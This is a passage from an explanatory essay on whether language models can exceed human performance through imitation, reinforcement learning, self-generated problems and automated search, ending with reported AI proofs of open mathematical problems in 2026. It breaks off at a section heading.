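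#### Learning more from less text

People can learn language from far fewer words than language models are trained on. A four-year-old who heard non-stop speech at 150 words a minute through all 16,000 waking hours would have heard 144 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is over 80,000 times as many. The gap in words remains large even though, as LeCun would point out, the child also learns from what it sees.

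A larger network may learn more from scarce data. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from the research group Forethought, discusses an estimate that the most efficient possible brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years, based on the usual relationship between model size and data. Human brains are much bigger and learn for a few decades. Forethought researcher James Tillman doubts the estimate. His colleague Tom Davidson thinks data shortages would not stop an intelligence explosion, which fits METR's view that data is not about to hold Anthropic back.

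OpenAI's figures are the best public evidence on whether pretraining is slowing. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the company's results for models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. At the new rate, it would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69, which is in the middle of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities.

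Silver and Sutton wrote in April 2025 that progress from human data was "demonstrably slowing". The slow decline until then fits that description, but what happened afterwards does not. Raschka (2026) takes the figures as evidence for the claim in his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

The figures don't show why the loss fell faster. OpenAI has not said how much human text the newest models used, and the test covers only code, which is easier to synthesise and check than most writing. A company could also improve its score by training on more code that resembles its own. More efficient methods probably contributed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who attributes much of the recent acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of computing power, and such methods sometimes also get more out of the same text.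 The results are good evidence that a shortage of human text had not slowed OpenAI's pretraining by late 2026, but weaker evidence about 2028, when the stock is more likely to be used up.

### What each claim predicts

All three claims concern what models can gain from human data. The predictions below are for models that learn from nothing else.

| Claim | Where progress would level off | What would count against the claim |
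|---|---|---|
| A perfect imitator gives the same mix of answers as people | Near the average of the people whose writing it continues | A model that beats every person in its training data without learning from rewards |
| Human text contains no discoveries | Near the best expert in each field | A model that makes a discovery missing from its training text |
| Human text will run out | At no particular level, but progress would slow from about 2028 | Pretraining that improves as fast as before after training sets stop growing |

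Researchers can test the first claim by training a model only on the work of people below a known skill level, as Zhang and colleagues did with chess players. To test the second, they could train a model only on text from before some discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. They would have to make sure that the training text contained no later documents, and they would have to choose a discovery recent enough that there is sufficient earlier text to train a capable model.

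Results from the leading models are harder to interpret, because those models also learn from rewards on checkable tasks. When one of them solves an open problem in mathematics, that is compatible with Silver and Sutton's argument, since a proof checker provides the kind of grounded signal they recommend. A discovery in a subject where the model's developers had used only human text and human ratings would be a better test of their argument.

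The pattern of slowing across subjects should also depend on the cause. If imitation or a lack of new knowledge is the limit, progress will slow as models approach human level, first in subjects where no program can check their work. A shortage of text would slow progress at about the same time in every subject that depends on pretraining, including those where models are still far below experts.

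## Can a model that only imitates people outperform them?

The proof that a perfect imitator can't beat the best expert in its training data assumes that the model gives each answer as often as the experts do, and that every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. Developers can make the first assumption false by changing a single setting. The second is false of most human writing, because people write more about what they know. If either assumption fails, an imitator can sometimes outperform everyone it learned from.

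Samuel Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, argued that human performance is not an upper bound on a model's performance. He gave two reasons. Models can be trained with reinforcement learning, which goes beyond imitation, and they train on far more text than any person could read, so they have more to memorise and combine. The second reason explains how a model could know more than any one person, but not how it could be right more often than the people who wrote about a question.

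### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single judge.

| Number of judges | Majority is right, if mistakes are independent | Majority is right, if everyone makes the same mistakes |
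|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 60% |

If all the judges learned the same false facts from the same textbook, they are right or wrong together, and a majority of 101 is no more accurate than one judge. Real groups fall somewhere between this and full independence. Suppose all the judges are wrong about the same fifth of the questions, and on the rest each is independently right 75% of the time. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall. A majority of 101 judges gets nearly all the other questions right, but it can't score above 80%.

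Choosing a language model's most probable answer is like taking a vote of this kind, because that answer is roughly the most common one among the writers. Developers control how strongly the model favors it with a setting called temperature, T, which replaces each probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/T). A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If three answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to about 66%, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it above 99%.

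A model that imitates several people can choose the best answer even when each of them usually misses it, as long as that answer is more common overall than any single mistake. Suppose one chess player finds the best move in some position 45% of the time and otherwise loses a bishop, while another finds it 45% of the time and otherwise loses a rook. Averaged over the two, the best move has a probability of 45% and each mistake has 27.5%, so a model that chooses the most likely move is always right in that position. Zhang and colleagues prove that this can work even with a single expert, if the expert's mistakes are random, and the model then plays as that person would without the lapses.

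### The chess experiment

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on games from Lichess, a chess website. They started with about a billion games from 2023 and removed those with players above a certain rating. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. Their training data contained only the moves and the result, without the rules or any images of the board.

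The team then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three settings rated about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of between 1450 and 1500, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. A player with a 450-point lead scores roughly 93% against an opponent, so the first model would have beaten the best players in its training data nearly every time. At higher temperatures, the models played more of the players' mistakes, and neither exceeded the top rating in its training data.

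The improvement came from a small number of positions. In games against the weakest Stockfish setting, lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to 40%, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move more often, 30% of the time instead of 23%. This fits how beginners lose, since they may play sensibly for most of a game and then make one terrible move. If different beginners make different terrible moves, a vote removes those moves.

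The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that those players were too similar to one another. In common positions, their moves varied less than those of players rated below 1300, whose moves varied less than those of players rated below 1000. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player lacks knowledge that a 2000 player has, and other 1500 players lack it too.

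Two of the models levelled off at about the same rating despite their different training data, so another possible explanation is that a network with 50 million weights can't play above about 1500 without seeing the board. Training a larger network on the same games would help show which explanation is right. Either way, training on weak players' games produced an average player, rated more than a thousand points below the best humans.

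Lower temperatures also improved language models' answers on a reading comprehension test. For long answers, though, lowering the temperature only roughly approximates picking the most popular answer, because the model chooses one token at a time. Suppose 40% of writers recommend a particular bishop move and 20% recommend each of three knight moves. The most likely first word is "knight", although the bishop move is the most popular. Sampling many complete answers and picking the most common one avoids this problem, but only when it is clear which answers agree.

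### Experts who know different things

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform the people in its training data. It can average their answers, pick the right expert for each question, or combine knowledge that no single person has all of.

To test each way separately, they built an imaginary world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts. They invented the names, so a model could not have been trained on them before. Simulated experts each knew some of the facts and, in the first two tests, held false beliefs about others. The experts wrote short paragraphs of sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss", and the researchers trained language models on those paragraphs. They then checked how many true facts the models could complete.

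| Route | What each expert knew | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging out errors | A random 20% of the facts | Over 80%, with 100 experts |
| Picking the right expert | 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain topics | Nearly 100%, with enough experts |
| Combining knowledge | The facts of one topic | 34%, or over 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step |

In the averaging test, the experts were each wrong about four facts in five, but the model was right about most of the facts. Each expert's false beliefs were random, so the wrong answers were spread over many possibilities, while the correct answer still made up 20% of the total. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to 20%. People's real misconceptions are seldom this random, so the result is a best case.

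#### Picking the right expert

Picking the right expert works even when most people share a misconception, as long as those who know better write more. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, including ten lawyers and ten doctors. Each lawyer writes 300 comments about law and one about medicine, each doctor does the reverse, and everyone else writes one about each. In each field, the specialists are right 90% of the time and everyone else is right 20% of the time.

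The lawyers then write 3,000 of the 3,990 comments about law, and about 73% of the comments about law are correct. The same is true of medicine. Even without a vote, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 is therefore right about 73% of the time across both subjects, while a lawyer or doctor averages only 55%. If the model instead chooses the most common answer, it can be right nearly every time, even if all the non-specialists believe the same falsehood. But if every member wrote the same amount, only 21% of the comments would be right, and the most common answer would be that falsehood.

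Chatbots probably seem to know more than any individual mainly because they learn from experts who write much of the text about their own subjects. This explanation also matches how people write more closely than the averaging test does, since lawyers do write most of the text about contract law. It fails for subjects where enthusiasts with mistaken views write the most.

#### Combining knowledge

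For the third test, Abreu and colleagues asked questions that needed two facts from different experts, such as which award the screenwriter of a film had received. One expert knew who wrote the film and another knew which award that writer had received, but no expert knew both. The training data included 80,000 examples of questions that a single expert could answer, so that the model could learn to connect two facts.

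The model could recall nearly all the individual facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly. Guessing from simple patterns, such as always naming the most common award, would have gotten 20% right. Rephrasing the facts in more varied ways raised the result to 37%. Having the model name the screenwriter before the award raised it to more than 60%, because each step then required only a fact that an expert had written down.

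In theory, a model biased toward simple solutions should do better than this. Connecting facts requires storing only the individual facts and one rule for linking them, while memorising answers requires storing every combined example. There were more combined examples (80,000) than individual facts (54,500), so connecting facts was the simpler solution unless the linking rule is very hard to learn. The model only partly learned to do this. Imitation can thus produce answers that nobody in the training data could have given, but in this experiment doing so was much less reliable than picking the right expert and depended heavily on writing out the steps.

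### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

The AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that the training task demands more than human ability. Suppose a website lists numbers followed by their two prime factors. The person who made the list picked 101 and 103, multiplied them and wrote down 10,403 first. A model predicting the text from left to right is given 10,403 and has to work out the factors. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can easily multiply them, but nobody has a practical way to recover them from the product, so predicting the list perfectly is far harder than writing it.

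Less artificial text has the same property. Scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, but the model has to predict the results from the description of the method. If better knowledge of biology raises the probability the model assigns to the correct result from 10% to 50%, its penalty on that token falls from 2.3 to 0.7. Training therefore continues to reward improvement after the model knows as much as the scientists did when they began. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes the same argument against the common belief that a model can't become smarter than the smartest writer in its training data.

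Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a reply to Yudkowsky that next-word prediction has no ceiling at human level. But he said that what a training objective rewards in theory is a poor guide to what a model will learn with limited computing power. He compared a mind that could predict his random slips to one that could predict lottery numbers. He added that human brains learn partly by predicting sensory input, which is just as hard to do perfectly, yet people have not become all-knowing. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also draws the comparison with brains, arguing that "next-token predictor" describes how a model is trained rather than how it thinks.

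In another reply, Christiano expected a predictor to become much smarter than people in the limit, but he gave an example of why the limit may not matter. In his example, a program plays rock paper scissors against someone who reveals their move in advance in an unbreakable code. Perfect play would require breaking the code, so in one sense the game is harder than proving a famous theorem, but a program that wins a third of its games has learned nothing impressive.

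Getting better at predicting results sections can earn a model little reward. If one token in 100,000 reports a surprising experimental result, lowering the penalty on those tokens by 1.6 lowers the average penalty by only 0.000016. A model with limited capacity will gain more by improving on common kinds of text first. Yudkowsky's argument refutes the claim that the prediction task stops rewarding ability at human level, but we can't use it to predict how far beyond that level a real model will get.

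### People against models at prediction

By 2022, language models were better than people at predicting the next token, the task models are trained on. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people read random web text and guess each next token. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. A model with 125 million weights, less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3, did better than every participant. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%, so practice didn't seem to help much.

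Part of the gap may exist because people aren't used to the way models divide text into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. The test also ignored how much probability people gave to their second and third guesses, so the researchers ran another. They showed 54 people two possible continuations and asked how likely each was to be the real one, then used the answers to estimate the penalty people would receive if they were scored as models are in training. People again did worse than a small model, GPT-2. This result is less certain, because people are bad at stating exact probabilities and some participants struggled to understand the scoring.

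People still wrote much more coherent text than GPT-2 did. Writing well requires finding one good continuation, while prediction requires judging how likely each plausible continuation is, including details that don't affect quality. Some of the models' advantage may also come from remembering facts and rare names. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model could beat people at prediction and still be poor at planning.

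Even a highly capable predictor might not show its ability in its answers. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who knows someone well enough to play them, mistakes included. She need not be as error-prone as the character, but the audience sees only the character's mistakes. Similarly, a model that can detect a forum user's error will still continue the post with the wrong answer.

Two commenters on his post disagreed about whether a better prompt could bring out the hidden ability. One, titotal, argued that a model trained only on human chess games would learn to imitate champions and would still lose badly to Stockfish. The other, Tom Shlomi, replied that some game records name the winner before the moves, so a good enough predictor given a record that starts with "White wins" should produce moves strong enough for White to win. Zhang and colleagues mention a model called Decision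 Transformer that works similarly. It is trained on records labelled with their scores and can outperform the best of them when prompted with a higher score.

Most subjects have no such label, so a model asked for superhuman work will imitate people who claim to have done it. For example, if a model that predicts well continues a paper titled "A cure for Alzheimer's disease", it will write the sort of paper that people have published under such titles, none of which contains a cure.

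Christiano suggests testing whether a model's ability goes beyond copying by comparing its direct prediction of how a news story will end with the prediction it reaches by writing out a person's step-by-step reasoning. If the reasoning gives better predictions, much of the model's useful ability comes from copying steps that people take. He expected copying human reasoning to be the most useful way to apply models to economically important work, and thought AI would transform the economy well before models could predict well enough without it. The experiment by Abreu and colleagues found better results with written steps, which fits this view, although its questions were far simpler than forecasting.

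### How far imitation reaches

In these experiments, imitators outperformed every contributor to their training data, but they didn't learn anything that was missing from the data as a whole. In the imaginary world, every correct answer was either something an expert had written or a combination of two such facts. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. Zhang and colleagues warn that their chess results are not evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert couldn't.

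Voting can even hinder discovery. If one mathematician in a thousand sees that a standard assumption is false, a low temperature makes the model less likely to repeat the insight, because it suppresses rare answers whether they are right or wrong. Picking the right expert helps only if the text shows that this mathematician is more reliable than the rest. Voting is more useful where many people already partly know the answer than at the edge of a field, where a superintelligence would have to outperform the best specialists.

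Better prediction is the only route with no such limit in principle, because it could extend to the results of future experiments, which nobody knows yet. None of this evidence shows a model reaching such knowledge from human text alone. A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* remarked that the question had become academic by 2024 because developers were already using synthetic data and other training methods too. It still matters for subjects where those methods work poorly and a model has to rely mainly on what people have written. In those subjects, imitation could plausibly produce a system that matches good specialists in every field at once and makes fewer careless mistakes. No individual has that range, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also requires far outperforming people within nearly every field.

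## Can reinforcement learning take models beyond human performance?

A model trained by imitation learns what people would probably do next, while reinforcement learning strengthens whatever succeeds, even if no person would have tried it. In the board game Go, reinforcement learning produced a program far stronger than any professional without using any human games. Its effect on language models is harder to judge because they are first pretrained on human text, and reinforcement learning may mostly make them more reliable at what they already learned in pretraining.

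### AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. Its networks had first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved through self-play, in which a program plays against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a new program, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and learned only from self-play, without any human games.

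The program has one network with two outputs: a probability p for each possible move, and an estimate v of who will win. Training repeats these steps:

1. In each position, the network guides a search through 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually finds a stronger move than the network would choose by itself.
2. The program plays the moves it has found until the game ends, and the rules decide the winner.
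3. Training adjusts the weights so that p moves towards the search's choices and v towards the actual result.

The penalty for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small term that discourages large weights. Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, and π reflects how often the search tried each move. The second part is the same cross-entropy that developers use in pretraining. AlphaGo Zero's network is therefore still an imitator, but the player it imitates is its own search, which is stronger than the network alone. When the network improves, the search improves too, so the target keeps rising.

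The team trained a second network with the same design on human games from KGS, an online Go server, to find out what such games would have contributed.

| Measure | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play for three days |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Squared error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength | Ahead at first | Ahead within 24 hours |

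The human-trained network predicted people's moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played worse. Presumably some of the moves where AlphaGo Zero differed from the professionals were improvements. (According to one sentence in the paper, the human-trained network also predicted winners better, but the published figures show the opposite.) The human-trained network learned from amateur games on the KGS server, so one trained only on professional games might have done better against AlphaGo Zero.

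After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days then beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 games to 0 online against top professionals, by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, which gave it no lasting advantage. It also relied on board features designed by people, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

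During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use and later favored variations that professionals had not known. It learned about ladders, long capturing sequences that can cross the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn about them early.

AlphaGo Zero needed search as well as learning from self-play to become superhuman. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the full program was rated 5,185. The network without search was still a strong player, but it was rated 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

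Go is unusually well suited to learning by self-play. The rules are exact, so a computer can simulate the result of any move without interacting with the outside world. Games take little enough computation to play by the million, and the winner of each is certain. A program that plays itself also always faces an opponent of equal strength, so it wins about half its games and has something to learn at every level. Silver and colleagues list little human knowledge as built in: the rules and scoring, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change it.

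### Rewarding correct answers

When language models train on checkable tasks, the reward comes from a program that checks their answers rather than from the result of a game. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the reward depends only on the model's final answer, not its reasoning. The reward is 1 if that answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't.

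A common version scores each attempt by its reward minus the average reward of its group. If three of sixteen attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.19, so each correct attempt scores +0.81 and each wrong one −0.19. Training therefore also makes the wrong attempts less probable. If all sixteen attempts fail or all sixteen succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

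This creates a difficulty that AlphaGo Zero didn't face, because it played against itself. A mathematics problem doesn't get easier for a weaker model, and a model that always fails gets no information about which attempts were closer to correct. Pretraining makes the method workable by giving the model a reasonable chance of solving some problems when reinforcement learning begins. This dependence on pretraining has led some researchers to doubt that the method adds anything new.

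### Does it add ability or only bring it out?

The best-known argument for doubt comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, across several model families and training algorithms. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better when k was small, but the original models overtook them when k was large.

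A hypothetical set of 100 problems shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves 30 of them in half of its attempts, 50 in 2% of attempts, and 20 never. After training, it solves 60 of the problems in 90% of attempts but never solves the other 40.

| Attempts allowed per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 54% |
| 16 | 44% | 60% |
| 256 | 80% | 60% |

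The trained model is more than three times as useful to someone who wants one good answer. But its range is narrower because training concentrated probability on the approaches that worked most often and removed some that worked occasionally. Yue and colleagues also found that the original models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. They concluded that the trained models' abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". By contrast, they found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add new patterns of reasoning.

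A large rise in the success rate is therefore weak evidence of new ability. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. Training that raises the rate from 1% to 50% has made an existing ability more reliable. If the model originally succeeded once in a million attempts, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts would be about 0.03%. Raising that rate to 50% would be much stronger evidence of new ability, since no practical number of attempts would have got the answer from the original model.

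Counting final answers can also overstate the original model's ability. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. Some of the original models' successes at large k may be lucky guesses, so it is important to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

The claim that an answer was already in the original model also means little without a number, such as a limit on how many attempts count. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in a literal sense every proof is already in it. AlphaGo Zero's random starting network would likewise have eventually played a perfect game by accident, yet nobody would say that training merely brought out a skill it already had.

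#### Longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia answered in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and programming. Most methods keep training stable by holding the model close to a fixed earlier copy of it. The team periodically replaced that copy, which let the model move further from where it started.

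On some of the logic puzzles, the starting model failed every sampled attempt, while the trained model succeeded reliably. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On several mathematics tests where the starting model was already good, the trained model did little better, or even worse, when both were allowed many attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Both results can be right if reinforcement learning mainly sharpens well-practised skills but can also build new ones in areas that pretraining covered poorly. However, the puzzles are narrow, and the starting model had already been trained on a stronger model's answers.

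#### Easier problems first

Longer training doesn't help with a problem that the model never solves. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, about one in 62,500 groups of sixteen attempts contains a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes training on a sequence of tasks that leads up to the hard ones. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) do this by showing the model part of a known solution and revealing less of it as the model improves.

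Suppose a problem takes four steps, and the model gets each one right 3% of the time. It then solves the whole problem slightly less than once in a million attempts. If the training program reveals the first three steps, the model only has to find the last one, and it succeeds 3% of the time, which is frequently enough to learn from.

| Steps revealed | Success rate when this stage begins | What the model learns |
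|---|---|---|
| Three | 3% | To get step four right half the time |
| Two | 1.5% | To get step three right half the time |
| One | 0.75% | To get step two right half the time |
| None | 0.4% | To get step one right half the time |

By the end of training, the model solves the whole problem about 6% of the time without help. Its success rate never fell below 0.4% during training, although it would have been one in a million without the hints. The original model could do each step, but in practice it could not combine them to solve the problem. Whether training added ability or brought it out therefore has no single answer in this example, because training brought out the ability to do the steps and added the ability to solve the whole problem.

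Revealing part of a solution as a hint works only if somebody already has the solution, so hints alone can't take a model past what people know. A series of easier problems avoids this limit, provided that each one is close enough to the next.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) instead addresses the loss of range. It gives more credit to correct attempts that the model was unlikely to produce, so that training doesn't keep strengthening only the model's most likely approach. Yue and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence about the methods companies were using in early 2025, but weaker evidence for a permanent limit, since several changes to those methods target the causes of that result.

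### Problems that models set for themselves

Self-play gave AlphaGo Zero an endless supply of games at the right level. Zhao and colleagues designed *Absolute Zero* (2025) to give language models something similar, with one model both writing and solving problems. Each problem concerns a short computer program. The model must predict the program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right, so people don't have to supply problems or solutions.

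The model also earns a reward for writing useful problems. If it solves a problem in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for writing that problem is 1 − s, or zero if s is zero. A problem solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, one solved in six earns 0.25, and one that is never or always solved earns nothing. The problems therefore stay near the limit of what the model can do, much as an equal opponent in Go keeps games at a player's level.

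This training used no outside problems, and it raised a seven-billion-weight programming model's average score on mathematics and programming tests by about ten percentage points. The model then did as well as similar models trained on tens of thousands of chosen examples. The "zero" refers only to the problems, since the model had already gone through pretraining on human text and code.

In Go, the only aim is to win, so any opponent that is hard to beat is worth practising against. But a program can be difficult for reasons that teach a model nothing, such as long arithmetic or pointless scrambling. Absolute Zero's reward measures how difficult a problem is, but not whether it is worth solving. R-Zero, a related system cited in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, extends the idea to mathematics questions. It treats the solver's most common answer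 as correct, and these answers became less reliable as the questions got harder. A model can't easily improve beyond its own level when it is trained on its own judgement of what is correct.

### Search with an automatic scorer

A model can also outperform people on a particular problem without learning anything, if it can make many attempts and a program can rank them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) works this way. People supply a starting program and a scoring program. Language models, whose weights stay fixed, suggest changes to the code. The scoring program rates each new version, and the best versions go into the next round.

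AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, needs 49. Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

Checking partial results makes this kind of search much more powerful. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and a model gets each one right in 1% of attempts. The chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one go is 0.01^100, or one in 10^200, which is effectively zero. If a proof checker can test each step separately, the model needs about 100 attempts per step, or 10,000 in total. It can then produce a proof that no mathematician has found, even if it is no better than a mathematician at any single step. So even if Yue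 and colleagues are right about what reinforcement learning adds, models could still go beyond people where a program can check their work. This example assumes that someone has already split the proof into the right 100 steps, which is often the hardest part of finding a proof.

### Open mathematical problems in 2026

Most mathematics benchmarks can't show that AI exceeds everyone, because whoever wrote a problem knew the answer. The best models now solve nearly all of FrontierMath, and probably no individual mathematician could match that across so many fields, but each problem was already within somebody's ability. Open problems are a better test, provided they really are open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*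 reports that he had to withdraw the claim. Thomas Bloom's website had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

#### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The claims of autumn 2026 are much stronger. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it doesn't. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to an internal AI system. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once and reached a solution after 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is about 100 years of continuous work. They could run code and consult stored material from the internet, so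 they started with access to much of what people had written on the subject.

OpenAI also produced a version in Lean, a programming language in which a small program checks every logical step. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge reported on 6 October that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs.

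The proof also covers an easier version of the problem than many mathematicians had hoped for, because an outside force pushes the fluid, though the official problem statement allows this. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, wrote on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Its rules require two years in print and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it can't accept the solution before late 2028.

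There is also a dispute about how much recent human work the system had available. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had released AI-assisted results on related equations a few hours before OpenAI's announcement. They had kept drafts in OpenAI's programming tool, and Buckmaster asked whether the company had used them. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work, and said the prompts could not have influenced the system through training either. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge published a 79-page paper claiming a breakdown with no outside force. Nobody could fully check it then, because a key step depends on a file of numerical data that they had not yet released.

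#### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-verified result came on the same day, when Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for anyone to read in full.

A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They checked four things:

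- The library's statement of the hypothesis is correct, and experts had already examined it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same raw proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is the one in the library.
- Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, accepted the proof.

Some of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. An error is still conceivable, but it would have to get past every checker. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told the New York Times that he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was right.

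This was a collaboration between Alpöge and Claude. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, some of which he admits he doesn't yet understand. Since nobody had proved the hypothesis in 167 years, Claude's part of the work probably exceeded what any mathematician could have done in the same time. But it doesn't show that Claude would have chosen a promising approach without him.

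#### Yang–Mills and the 722 manuscripts

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The problem concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, and the first half is to show that the theory is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists checked whether the Lean version of the proof, about a million lines long, stated the right problem, and on 10 November they said it did, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI announced two other results on the same day, extending the Kakeya conjecture to any number of dimensions and disproving the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It released the AI's output for both so that experts could examine it.

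In its largest release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model that had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results, or about one family for every eleven problems, which gives a better idea of how often the models succeed. The average result used computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claims including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

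These results are less certain than the Riemann proof. Many have Lean versions, but a company representative said OpenAI had published about half of them without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more. Those 17 are a small share of the 722, but they include only the mistakes that OpenAI found quickly. Even if half of the families were wrong or already known, about 186 would remain, far more than any mathematician could produce in the same time.

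#### What these proofs say about reinforcement learning

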